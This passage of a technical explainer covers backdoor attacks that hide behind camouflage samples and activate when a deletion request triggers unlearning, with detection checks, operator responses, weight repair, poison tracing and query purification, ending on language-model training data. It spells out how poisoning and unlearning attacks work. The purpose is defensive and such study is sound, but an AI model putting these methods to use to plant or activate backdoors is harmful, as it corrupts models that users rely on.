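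The law is less settled for the trained model. Under Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, by reasonably likely means. Regulators decide this case by case and expect documentation. The opinion sets no technical standard for unlearning. In February 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, accepted that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns the model itself.

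Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* cites a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage app Ever delete its users' data and the models trained on it.

### Deleting the record and updating the model

Deleting the stored picture and removing its influence from the model are separate steps, and only the second can activate a dormant backdoor. If a service can show that its image classifier is anonymous, it may be able to delete the file and keep the current model unchanged. That only postpones the problem, because the next full retraining will use the backdoor samples without the deleted camouflage.

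The operator should run all checks within the deadline and before deleting any files, because nobody can score the pictures named in the request or look for a pattern they share once they are gone. Keeping suspicious pictures as evidence requires a legal basis. Article 17 has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but it doesn't cover keeping everything just in case.

### Two checks on the requested pictures

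When Zhang and colleagues introduced the BAU attack, they also proposed two ways to recognise camouflage samples in a deletion request. Both use only the current model's outputs for the pictures in the request, so they take very little computation.

The first check measures the model's uncertainty. A model usually fits its honest training pictures with high confidence. Camouflage samples are harder to fit, because the backdoor samples pull the model towards a different answer for the same trigger. If $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, the Gini impurity of its answer is

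$$G(x) = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2.$$

A prediction of 99% "frog" and 1% "airplane" has an impurity of 0.02. For a frog with a checkerboard, the prediction might be 60% "frog" and 40% "airplane", which has an impurity of 0.48. The service rejects a request if the impurity is above a chosen threshold.

The second check needs a service that splits its training data into shards, as SISA does. It compares the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the $K$ shard models give to the picture's correct class, and calculates their standard deviation:

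$$S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2}$$

Only one shard model trained on the picture that the contributor wants deleted. If it is an ordinary picture of a frog, the other models should still recognise it, and the five models might give probabilities such as 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If the picture shows a frog with a checkerboard, the model that trained on it might give 0.95 and the others 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues call the standard deviation "sub-model similarity", but a high value means that the models disagree.

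### Results against BAU

Zhang and colleagues tested both checks on equal numbers of camouflage samples and honest pictures. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a random camouflage sample gets a more suspicious score than a random honest picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These results are for the patch version of BAU, before any deletions.

| Image collection | Uncertainty, one model | Uncertainty, five shards | Agreement, three shards | Agreement, five shards | Agreement, nine shards |
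|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| Clothing | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| Traffic signs | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 0.755 |

The uncertainty check and the agreement check both get worse with more shards, probably for different reasons. The attacker has to add samples to compensate, so each shard's model sees nearly as much camouflage as before but much less honest data. The model can then fit the camouflage more confidently, which weakens the uncertainty check. Models trained on less data also disagree more about honest pictures, which weakens the agreement check.

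The uncertainty check did better against the version of BAU that targets a single image. With one model, its AUROC was 0.909 on the clothing dataset, 0.947 on digits and 1.000 on the other two datasets. This is useful because that attack needs too few samples for a quota to stop it.

The scores also change as deletions proceed. For the patch attack on digits, the uncertainty check's AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.962 after four fifths of the camouflage samples had been deleted. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.958 after three fifths had been deleted, then fell to 0.806 with further deletions. The operator should therefore score each request with the current model instead of reusing scores from before release.

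### Results against UBA-Inf

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with their own attack, whose camouflage the model fits more easily. They set the uncertainty check to pass 90% of honest pictures and deleted only the camouflage samples that passed it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

| Image collection | One model, no check | One model, uncertainty check | Three shards, agreement check | Five shards, agreement check |
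|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 73.20% | 92.09% | 90.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 90.21% | 23.00% | 59.86% |
| Traffic signs | 99.89% | 86.92% | 1.68% | 55.40% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 92.26% | 81.38% | 77.23% | 76.45% |

Without the agreement check, the sharded models had an ASR of at least 99.94% on the first three collections and 82% to 88% on the reduced ImageNet.

The partial-deletion results for the same attack give a rough estimate of how many samples the uncertainty check rejected, assuming those samples were about as effective as the rest. On traffic signs, deleting 90% of the camouflage also produced an ASR of 86.92%, so the check probably rejected about 10% of the samples. The same comparison gives about 8% on digits and 18% on CIFAR-10. Since the check rejects 10% of honest pictures by design, it did no better than chance on digits and traffic signs.

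The agreement check did much better on digits and traffic signs with three shards, but lost part of its advantage with five. The attack success rate (ASR) of 1.68% on traffic signs is lower than rejection alone can explain. In the main experiment with three shards, the ASR was 23.31% before any deletion, so a service that refused every request should have stayed near that level. The check evidently kept the backdoor from activating, but the 1.68% figure is doubtful.

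With approximate unlearning and the uncertainty check, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 53% and 85%. Oddly, on CIFAR-10, the ASR after unlearning with PUMA was 80.44% with or without the check, as if the check had rejected nothing, although it clearly rejected some samples before full retraining.

An operator can't rely solely on a threshold that fails one honest picture in ten to decide which requests to refuse. If 70 honest contributors each ask to delete one picture in a week, about seven requests will fail the check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the check raises an alarm, the operator carry out the deletion and then scan the resulting model. A failed check then creates more work for the operator but doesn't deprive anyone of the right to erasure.

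Scoring whole requests should be more informative than scoring single pictures. If the check rejects 18% of camouflage on CIFAR-10, it would reject about 36 pictures in a request to delete 200 camouflage pictures, compared with about 20 in an honest request of that size. The gap is almost four standard deviations if the rejections are independent. Neither research group tested this. Scoring whole requests would not help on traffic signs, where the check rejected camouflage and honest pictures at about the same rate, and an attacker can weaken it by spreading the request over many accounts.

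The agreement check would probably also fail if the service keeps each account's samples in one partition. If one account supplied all the backdoor and camouflage samples, the other sub-models were trained without the checkerboard, so they classify the frog correctly with high confidence and their predictions agree. However, that attacker controls only one sub-model's vote, so partitioning gives some protection.

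### Harmful requests without camouflage

Some unlearning methods let an attacker do harm by deleting ordinary pictures. In 2024, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, described an attacker who uploads only honest data and later chooses which of it to withdraw. A first-order method updates the weights by

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \mu\sum_{z \in D_u}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta^*),$$

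where $D_u$ is the set of deleted pictures and $\mu$ sets the size of the step. Each deleted picture pushes the weights in a particular direction. The attacker simulates this update and searches for a small set of pictures and a faint trigger that work together, so that the updated model assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had supplied 10% of the training data reached an attack success rate of 72.3% by deleting 2.1% of the training set, about 1,050 pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. When the attacker had supplied half of the data, the attack success rate was 92.3%, but accuracy fell to 78.9%.

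These experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from the deletion. In the comparison runs, Liu and colleagues both deleted random pictures and used a random trigger, which gave an ASR of about 2%. A trigger optimised against the model might fool it even without deletion, and Liu and colleagues don't report that trigger's ASR on the original model.

The attacker also has to contribute a very large amount of data. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, which would take 250 accounts at 20 pictures each. Those results also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. When the attacker could only query the model and had supplied 40% of the data, the attack success rate ranged from 22.3% to 64.8%.

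Mixing the attacker's deletions with honest ones did not reliably stop the attack. In a test where the attacker held 40% of the data, the attack success rate was still about 75% when 60% of the deleted pictures came from other users. Liu and colleagues tested this version only with approximate unlearning. Full retraining would produce a model trained only on honest pictures, which would not teach it the trigger.

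In a second version, the attacker also uploads a few correctly labelled backdoor samples. With 250 of them, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 23.0% before deletion. By requesting deletions, an attacker with 10% of the data raised the ASR to 45.0%. An attacker with half the data raised it to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 72.7%. This version also worked better than random deletions under SISA, but in that test the attacker knew which shards held his data, and his backdoor samples made up 3% of the training set.

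### Altered pictures and record matching

A service that no longer has its training data may ask users to send in the pictures they want it to forget. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* shows that a user can send altered versions instead and make the model forget far more than it learned from the originals. The user queries the model to find small changes that move each picture close to the boundary with another class. A gradient-based unlearning method then shifts that boundary when it removes the picture.

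With CIFAR-10, unlearning 400 unaltered airplanes lowered accuracy on airplanes from 87.8% to 81.7%. Unlearning altered versions of the same 400 lowered it to about 29.5%, and unlearning 2,000 altered pictures lowered it to about 2%. The user could also influence which wrong label the model gave. After unlearning 2,000 airplanes altered towards "cat", the model labelled as cats 378 of the 878 test airplanes it had previously recognised correctly, compared with five after an honest deletion.

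This attack plants no trigger, and the operator can detect the damage by measuring accuracy for each class before releasing the new model. Overall accuracy is a weaker test because averaging across classes hides most of the damage to the airplane class. With 400 altered pictures, overall accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 79.3% after an honest deletion.

Matching deletion requests against stored records prevents the attack. Huang and colleagues describe the defence from that study, in which the service stores a hash of every training picture and rejects requests whose pictures don't match. The hash has to be exact because the altered pictures look almost the same as the originals, and a fingerprint that tolerates small changes, like the one used in data screening, might accept them. If the service still has the training data, users can select pictures from their upload history, and the service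 can unlearn its own stored copies. This also avoids rejecting an honest user whose phone has recompressed a picture.

The service should match the account as well as the picture, so nobody can delete another person's data. Together, these two rules block UNCLEAN in its original form.

Checking that the samples are in the training set and belong to the person requesting deletion doesn't stop dormant backdoors, because the camouflage samples meet both conditions. Zhao and colleagues designed their clean-label attack for a service that makes both checks. The attack by Liu and colleagues also passes them, since all the deleted pictures are genuine uploads.

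Another proposed defence compares the gradient of each picture in a deletion request with those of other pictures in its class and leaves out the unusual ones. Huang and colleagues report that it fails against UBA-Inf, citing a plot of gradients in which camouflage and honest pictures mix completely. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, so this is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

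### Four possible responses

Once a request passes record matching, the operator has four main options. The table shows how each would affect a dormant patch attack if the service uses full retraining.

| Response | Backdoor and camouflage samples in one account | Samples in separate accounts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stays dormant | Stays dormant | Needs a legal ground, and the backdoor samples remain |
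| Delay and batch | Becomes active when the service processes the batch | Same | Only gains time |
| Remove all of the account's data from training | Disappears | Becomes active | Loses honest data |
| Retrain and rescan before release | Becomes active in a private copy, where a scanner may find it | Same | Takes computation, and some triggers evade scanners |

Refusing a deletion request is the weakest long-term choice, even where the law allows it. The service has to keep the attacker's camouflage samples in every future training run, and losing them later activates the backdoor. Refusing makes more sense as a temporary measure while the operator investigates.

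### Using the delay to find the trigger

Although batching deletion requests doesn't weaken an attack under full retraining, it gives the operator time to review the requests together. Forty accounts that each delete five pictures may look ordinary individually, but they are much more suspicious if all 200 pictures have the same checkerboard in the corner.

The request can also help the operator find the backdoor samples. During data screening, he has to search all 50,000 pictures for an unknown pattern. After the request, he can look for a pattern in the 200 pictures it lists and then search the remaining data for it. In the UBA-Inf example, the search should return 600 pictures with the same checkerboard, all labelled "airplane", though many show something else. He can hold those pictures back before he carries out the deletion, so the retrained model never learns the backdoor.

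Nobody appears to have tested this search on deletion requests. Like the search during data screening, it should work best for a fixed patch. A shared pattern may be harmless, so the operator should check the labels of the remaining pictures before holding any back.

### Removing the whole account

A simpler rule is to stop training on everything an account has contributed as soon as its owner asks to delete any of it. The owner's other pictures can stay in their album, because leaving pictures out of training doesn't require erasing them. The service should explain this rule when people sign up.

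Deleting only the camouflage samples $C$ named in the request leaves the honest data $D$ and the backdoor samples $P$ in the training set. If one account supplied both $P$ and $C$, deleting all of that account's data leaves only $D$, and a model retrained on $D$ has no backdoor.

The attacker can avoid this by uploading $P$ from one account and $C$ from another. When the attacker uses the second account to request deletion, the rule removes only $C$, and the service again trains on $D \cup P$. None of the studies described here tests this rule, so both results are inferred from the training sets, not from experiments. They also assume full retraining. An approximate method might leave part of the backdoor behind even when it unlearns both $P$ and $C$.

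If the service limits uploads to 20 pictures per account, the attacker may not need extra accounts to keep the backdoor samples separate from the camouflage. The 800 samples of UBA-Inf need 40 accounts in any case, so he can put the backdoor samples in 30 and the camouflage in the other ten. Every picture in those 30 accounts then has a false label. A label check that catches 90% of false labels would dispute about 18 of the 20 pictures in each of them, compared with about 14 if every account had a mixture. The rule therefore makes a patch attack somewhat easier to find before training, but not a clean-label attack.

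The operator can combine the rule with the search for a shared pattern. If the search finds pictures in other accounts that match those in a request, the operator can leave out those accounts too. An attacker would then have to hide the connection between his accounts and use a trigger that the search can't find.

Whole-account removal also restricts the attack that Liu and colleagues built from honest pictures, because the attacker can no longer withdraw only the most useful ones. An attacker with 250 accounts could still choose which accounts to withdraw, but much less precisely. Liu and colleagues did not test this multi-account version.

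Whole-account removal also discards data that honest users didn't ask to delete. Suppose everyone has contributed 20 pictures, and 5% of contributors each ask to delete one. Deleting only those pictures removes 0.25% of the data, while removing everything from those accounts removes 5%. A service could limit the loss by removing whole accounts only when a request fails a check or shares a pattern with others.

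### Retraining and rescanning before release

Of the four options, only retraining and rescanning tests the model the service is about to release, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker arranged his accounts. It works well against a patch trigger, which Neural Cleanse detected after deletion, but the older scanners missed the Narcissus trigger. The checks on requests can help by showing which new versions need a more thorough scan or a search for the trigger.

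A deletion request still stands if carrying it out triggers an alarm, and the operator shouldn't put the camouflage back into training to suppress the backdoor. The operator should first look for backdoor samples among the pictures that share a pattern with those in the request, and among other uploads from that account and any linked to it. If the operator can't find them before the deadline, they can release a model trained only on trusted data, or on the contributions that passed every check. This will probably reduce accuracy somewhat, but it lets the operator complete the deletion without releasing the model that triggered the alarm.

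## Cleaning the data and the model after a backdoor is found

After a scanner alarm or a strange misclassification, the operator has two things to repair: the training data and the model. If they repair only the model, the next deletion or retraining can bring the backdoor back. A safe order is:

1. Contain the attack. Pause training on new contributions, postpone pending deletions as far as the law allows, and save the data, the model and any queries that produced suspicious answers.
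2. Trace the backdoor samples and the accounts that uploaded them.
3. Remove the backdoor samples from the training data.
4. Retrain the model, or repair its weights if retraining is impossible.
5. Test the new model before releasing it.

The service still needs a model to run in the meantime. The safest choice is a version from before the attacker's first upload, although it may have been trained on pictures that honest users have since asked to delete. The version from just before the deletion that activated the backdoor is a poor substitute, because using it would undo that deletion.

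The final test is easier than the tests before release because an operator who has found some backdoor samples usually knows the trigger and can measure the attack success rate (ASR) directly.

### Three ways to repair the weights

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation all change an existing model using a set of trusted clean pictures. None of them needs the trigger or the original training data.

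Fine-tuning continues training on the clean pictures, usually in small steps. None of those pictures has a checkerboard, so they don't contradict the rule that a checkerboard means "airplane". The rule fades only because training changes weights that are used for both the rule and ordinary recognition.

In fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, the operator runs the clean pictures through the model and records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds on average. They then switch off these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean pictures falls below a chosen limit. A neuron that responds only to the checkerboard barely responds to clean pictures, so it should be among the first switched off. Finally, the operator fine-tunes the remaining network. The method works less well if the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary recognition.

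Neural attention distillation, from 2021, uses two copies of the model. The operator fine-tunes one copy on the clean pictures to make a teacher, and the other copy, still with its backdoor, becomes the student. For each picture, the outputs of a layer are combined into an attention map $A$, which shows where in the picture that layer responds most strongly. The student then trains on the clean pictures with the loss

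$$L = \ell(z,\theta_S) + \beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{A_S^l}{\lVert A_S^l\rVert_2} - \frac{A_T^l}{\lVert A_T^l\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2.$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, weighted by $\beta$, compares the student's map with the teacher's at several layers $l$. Matching the maps directly trains the middle layers, which plain fine-tuning may leave almost unchanged.

### Repair before and after a deletion

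Huang and colleagues tested all three methods on UBA-Inf, before and after deleting the camouflage samples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch trigger on CIFAR-10. PUMA and GBU are the approximate unlearning methods mentioned earlier.

| Repair method | Repair only, camouflage still in place | Repair, then PUMA | Repair, then GBU | Full retraining, then repair | PUMA, then repair | GBU, then repair |
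|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.94% | 80.44% | 83.60% | 100% | 80.44% | 83.60% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.18% | 80.44% | 80.95% | 10.14% | 11.63% | 10.24% |
| Fine-pruning | 5.00% | 72.68% | 83.13% | 7.86% | 5.25% | 5.19% |
| Attention distillation | 14.87% | 70.60% | 87.54% | 8.24% | 8.02% | 7.93% |

Fine-tuning the model before the deletion weakened an already weak backdoor, lowering its attack success rate (ASR) to 8.18%. Approximate unlearning then raised the ASR to about 80%, almost as high as it would have been without fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned after unlearning instead, the ASR fell to 10% to 12%.

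The ASR after fine-tuning and PUMA, 80.44%, is the same as for PUMA without repair, although accuracy on clean pictures differs between the two. The match may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The other five results for repair before deletion, all between 70% and 88%, support the same conclusion.

Huang and colleagues write that repairing first lowers the final ASR, and it did in 17 of their 24 combinations of image collection, repair method and unlearning method. The largest reductions were on the reduced ImageNet, where the ASR ended at 40% to 45% instead of 64% to 72%. In six others, the ASR ended higher than without repair. On handwritten digits, for example, it was 99.56% after fine-pruning and GBU, compared with 89.01% after GBU alone.

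The backdoor probably returns because clean pictures never teach the model what to do with a checkerboard. Approximate unlearning then pushes the model away from the correct labels of the camouflage samples, which are pictures of frogs and ships with checkerboards. If the model still links the checkerboard to "airplane" at all, "airplane" is an easy wrong answer to move towards. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

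The order also affects accuracy on clean pictures, which was 85.62% when fine-tuning came before PUMA and 91.88% when it came after. In the second case, fine-tuning also repaired some of the damage from unlearning.

### Why exact unlearning discards an earlier repair

Exact unlearning also cancels an earlier repair, because it retrains the model from scratch. Suppose the operator fine-tunes the weights $\theta^*$ into repaired weights $\theta'$, and a contributor then deletes the camouflage samples $C$. The service retrains on the honest data and the backdoor samples, $D \cup P$, without using $\theta'$, and gets the same backdoored model it would have had without the repair.

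A service that uses SISA has a similar problem with its saved copies of the weights, because restarting a sub-model from a copy made before the repair undoes the repair to that sub-model. The operator would have to delete or repair those copies too. Even then, further training on $P$ could restore the backdoor.

Repairing the model works only until the next training run that includes the backdoor samples. An honest user who deletes their data can trigger that run as easily as the attacker can.

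### What repair after deletion leaves behind

Even in the right order, repair didn't remove the patch backdoor completely. After full retraining and fine-tuning, the ASR was 10.14%, so about 91 of 900 triggered test pictures still went to the target class. A clean model with the same 92% accuracy would send about eight there if its mistakes were spread evenly. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try several pictures.

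Repair did much worse against the Narcissus trigger. After full retraining without the camouflage samples, the ASR was 90.45% with fine-tuning, 88.80% with fine-pruning and 83.50% with attention distillation. After approximate unlearning with PUMA, the same repairs left it between 50.90% and 55.46%. It is unclear why repair worked better after PUMA, since the ASR before repair was 97.84%, slightly higher than after retraining.

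The older scanners also miss this trigger, so an operator who relies on them could overlook a Narcissus backdoor. If the operator then learned of it some other way, weight repair could fail to remove it. Finding the backdoor samples and retraining without them is more dependable.

### Tracing the samples behind one wrong answer

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single misclassified input, such as an image of a frog with a checkerboard that the model labelled "airplane". The method needs this input, the model and all the training data, but it works without knowing the type of attack or the number of backdoor samples.

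It relies on a simple test. Let $x_a$ be the misclassified picture and $y_a$ the wrong label. Let $F$ be the current model and $F^-$ a model trained without some group of pictures $D_1$. The group counts as innocent if

$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a),$$

which means that the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without the group. Suppose the current model gives "airplane" a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. If removing a group of ordinary ships changes the probability to 96%, the loss falls to 0.04, so the ships are innocent. If removing another group cuts the probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.3, and that group stays under suspicion.

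Testing every possible group would be impossible, so the method narrows the search in steps:

1. For each training picture, calculate the gradient that would push the model's last layer towards giving every class the same probability. Pictures with similar gradients have a similar influence on the model.
2. Divide the pictures into two clusters by these gradients.
3. Imitate the removal of each cluster by fine-tuning the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest.
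4. Discard a cluster that passes the innocence test, and divide what remains again.
5. Stop when no further cluster can be discarded.

For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, the method found 98.9% of the backdoor samples, and 99.5% of the pictures it identified were backdoor samples. Tracing with influence functions on CIFAR-10 reached less than 69% on both measures. The method took about 11 minutes on CIFAR-10 and under two and a half hours on ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million pictures. It also found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples in three kinds of clean-label attack, one of them on malware classifiers.

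The attacker in the patch experiment supplied 10% of the training data, or 5,000 pictures on CIFAR-10, so the method would have missed about 55 backdoor samples and wrongly flagged about 25 honest pictures. UBA-Inf and BAU used only a few hundred backdoor samples, and groups this small may be harder to separate. Even 25 false matches could lead an operator to accuse 25 honest users, so the operator should look for several matches from one account, or a shared trigger, before acting against its owner.

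None of the six attacks in the main tests used camouflage samples, but the innocence test would probably misclassify such samples as innocent. If they hold the probability of "airplane" at 60%, the loss is 0.51. Removing them raises the probability to 99% and lowers the loss to 0.01, so they would pass the test and the search would continue among the backdoor samples. This mistake helps the repair, because the camouflage samples work against the backdoor, but it could also clear the accounts that uploaded them.

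Tracing should be easier after a dormant backdoor becomes active, because only an ordinary backdoor attack remains in the training data. The service can use its deletion log to identify the accounts that supplied the camouflage, if it is still allowed to keep that information. An attacker could also have the backdoor samples deleted after using them. Tracing would then find nothing, but a fully retrained model would not learn the backdoor either.

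Federated training needs another method, because the service never receives the pictures. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a misclassified input to the participants responsible for the error. They report that this worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it.

### When the operator finds only some of the backdoor samples

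Tracing and screening may find only part of an attack. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied how much is enough. If $S_m$ is the full set of manipulated samples and $S_f$ the part the operator has identified, then

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

is the share identified. Ordinary unlearning only has to remove the influence of $S_f$. Corrective unlearning has to remove the influence of all of $S_m$, including samples the operator doesn't know about.

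On CIFAR-10, the researchers planted 500 backdoor samples with a few white pixels in the corner. Retraining without the identified samples did not help until the operator had identified at least 80% of the 500. That left 100, or 0.2% of the training set. The earlier one-pixel attack also still worked with about that many samples.

Removing most of the backdoor samples can achieve almost nothing, even with a perfect retraining method. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that a retrained model should not be the standard when manipulated samples may remain in the data the service keeps.

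One method, selective synaptic dampening, did work with few identified samples. It estimates how important each weight is for the identified samples and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights for which the ratio of the first to the second is unusually high. With only 10% of the backdoor samples identified, or 50 pictures, it largely restored correct answers on pictures with the trigger. But accuracy on other pictures fell from 90.5% to roughly 81.6% on CIFAR-10, and by about three points on CIFAR-100.

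Selective synaptic dampening seems to work because a backdoor triggered by a simple patch depends heavily on a few weights. Goel and colleagues found some with ratios around 800. They also tested data in which half the cats were labeled "dog" and half the dogs were labeled "cat". The highest ratio there was below 200, and the method failed completely. Cover samples make a model combine the trigger with other features of the picture, so they may spread the backdoor over more weights. Nobody appears to have tested the method on an attack that uses them.

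The experiments also assume that the identified samples are a random selection of all the manipulated ones. Operators often find samples through a single account, and those may all show the same version of the trigger. Before accepting a loss of nine points, operators should use the samples they have to search for more. If the trigger is a fixed patch, 50 examples should be plenty for a pattern search. Goel and colleagues point out that such a search may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle and few samples have been identified.

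An operator who doesn't know the trigger also needs a way to choose how strongly to dampen the weights. Goel and colleagues give equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and the share of identified samples whose predicted class changes. The second measurement matters because the setting with the best overall accuracy may leave the backdoor in place.

### A clean-up that activates the backdoor

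An incomplete clean-up can activate a dormant backdoor in the same way as a quarantine that holds back only the camouflage samples.

Huang and colleagues trained models with different sample counts, and the results give an idea of the risk. For an attack that starts with 1,000 backdoor samples and 1,000 camouflage samples on CIFAR-10, the table shows the ASR of a model trained with the counts that would remain after different clean-ups. Each model had its own set of camouflage samples, so these are comparisons, not results of real clean-ups.

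| What the clean-up removes | Backdoor + camouflage samples left | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 + 1,000 | 10.74% |
| 800 backdoor samples | 200 + 1,000 | 2.34% |
| 800 of each kind | 200 + 200 | 6.07% |
| 800 camouflage samples | 1,000 + 200 | 31.14% |

Removing all the camouflage would presumably raise the ASR to about 100%, as it did with 600 backdoor samples.

Ordinary data maintenance could remove the camouflage and leave the backdoor samples, even if nobody suspects an attack. A filter for poor-quality pictures might do this with ReVeil, because its camouflage contains random noise and its backdoor samples are cleaner. A rule that deletes uploads after a year would do the same if the attacker uploaded the camouflage a few months before the backdoor samples. These examples are inferences from how the attacks work, since the studies tested only deletions that the attacker requested.

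Data filters can also remove camouflage and backdoor samples at different rates. On traffic signs, a chart from Huang and colleagues appears to show that D-BR caught 67 of UBA-Inf's roughly 98 camouflage samples, but only about 30% of its roughly 314 backdoor samples. That would leave about seven backdoor samples per camouflage sample, up from about three. The ASR after filtering was still around 20%, so this imbalance wasn't enough to activate the backdoor.

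The operator should remove the mislabelled pictures, which create the backdoor, before the camouflage samples, or remove both before the same training run. The operator should never release a version of the model produced partway through the clean-up. In a clean-label attack, the pictures to remove first are those from the target class that carry the trigger.

The operator can also replace the attacker's camouflage with samples that the attacker can't withdraw, by pasting the trigger onto trusted pictures from other classes and keeping their correct labels. Huang and colleagues based their camouflage on a repair of this kind, in which a defender reconstructs the trigger and tunes the model on correctly labelled pictures that carry it. If the operator's samples stay in the training set, they also offset backdoor samples that the search missed.

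Like the attacker's camouflage, this replacement suppresses the backdoor but may not remove it. The operator should therefore also remove backdoor samples, then measure the ASR on triggered pictures that were not used in the repair.

### Purifying queries when nobody can change the model

A company that buys answers from someone else's model can't retrain or prune it. An operator may need temporary protection while a new model trains. Both can clean each picture before the model receives it.

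Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, do this in three stages, without any access to the model:

1. A network looks for a patch that doesn't belong in the picture, and a second network fills in the area. Both learn from clean pictures with random artificial patches.
2. Another network estimates any faint pattern blended across the whole picture, and the system subtracts it.
3. The system adds a little noise to disrupt nearly invisible triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by repeated denoising.

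The order of the stages matters here too. When the researchers ran the noise stage before the second stage, the attack success rate of a blended trigger was 26% instead of 4%, because the noise mixed the pattern more thoroughly with the picture.

On CIFAR-10, purification cut the attack success rate of eleven attacks from at least 89% to between 0.9% and 4.4%. The model then correctly classified 75% to 91% of the purified triggered pictures. The system also alters clean pictures, which lowered accuracy on them by 1.9 to 7.8 points, and by about five more points on average when the purifying networks had been trained on a different image collection.

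Purification also makes each answer slower. Li and colleagues put the delay at about 30 times that of the model alone. Purification fails if the trigger is a natural part of the picture. In one such attack, the trigger was the green colour of a car, which the system left in place.

Li and colleagues did not test a backdoor activated by deletion. When the trigger is a patch, activation by deletion should make little difference, because the system changes only the picture and the activated backdoor responds to the same checkerboard as an ordinary one. Narcissus was not among the eleven attacks they tested, and the second stage might not detect its pattern, which resembles real features of the target class.

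Purifying pictures might also help with tracing. If the model labels a picture "airplane" before purification and "frog" afterward, that picture could be the starting point that Shan and colleagues need. But a four-point loss in accuracy means that the labels of at least 400 of every 10,000 clean pictures also change, so the operator would have to look for a pattern that many of the relabeled pictures share.

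### Choosing a repair

The choice of cleanup method depends on what the operator still has. Whenever the service can change the model, it should carry out pending deletions before repairing the weights, and test the result before release.

| What the operator still has | What to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| All training data, the model and a query that set off the backdoor | Trace the backdoor samples, remove them and retrain fully | Small or camouflaged attacks may be harder to trace |
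| All training data and some of the backdoor samples | Search for the rest by their shared pattern, then retrain | Retraining may achieve nothing if 100 or so remain |
| The same, but the search finds no more | Use selective synaptic dampening as a temporary repair | May cost about nine points of accuracy, and untested with camouflage |
| All training data, but no known samples or trigger | Screen again without the deleted camouflage, then retrain on what passes | A clean-label trigger may pass the filters |
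| The model and a clean set, but no training data | Fine-prune or use attention distillation after each deletion | Leaves 5% to 8% ASR for the patch and 51% to 89% for Narcissus |
| A large clean set, but no contributions worth trusting | Train a new model on the clean set alone | Lower accuracy if the set is small |
| Queries only | Purify each picture before the model receives it | Slower answers, and no protection against natural triggers |

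## Services that train language models on user data

Nearly all the experiments on camouflage samples used small image classifiers, so there is less evidence about services that train language models on their users' text. Researchers have planted ordinary backdoors in language models through simulated web pages and fine-tuning sets, and have changed models' answers through user ratings. But apparently no one has published an experiment in which a contributor hides a backdoor in a language model with camouflage samples and then activates it with a deletion request.

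Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference tuning trains it on ratings of its replies. Users can contribute data to all three stages. For a language model, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

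### Who controls the prompt and the reply

When a language model is trained on chats, it learns to produce the reply, as an image classifier learns to produce a picture's label. The model normally writes the replies in those chats, so a user who wants to plant a backdoor has to get it to produce the bad reply first, unless the service also trains on users' corrections.

| Route | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the reply | Whose model changes |
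|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | The attacker writes the whole document | Same | The shared model |
| Chat logs | The user | The model, unless users can edit it | The shared model, if the provider trains on chats |
| Ratings | The user | The model, but the user decides whether it counts as good | The shared model, if the provider trains on ratings |
| Uploaded fine-tuning set | The customer | The customer | Normally only the customer's own version |

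The last route gives an attacker the most control but usually the least reach. A customer that poisons its own tuned model mostly harms its own product, and the provider's other customers are safe as long as the tuned weights stay separate. The risk spreads if the provider also trains a shared model on the uploads, or if the customer publishes the tuned model. If the customer collected the examples from its own users or contractors, it needs to run the checks on contributors itself, because the provider sees only one account.

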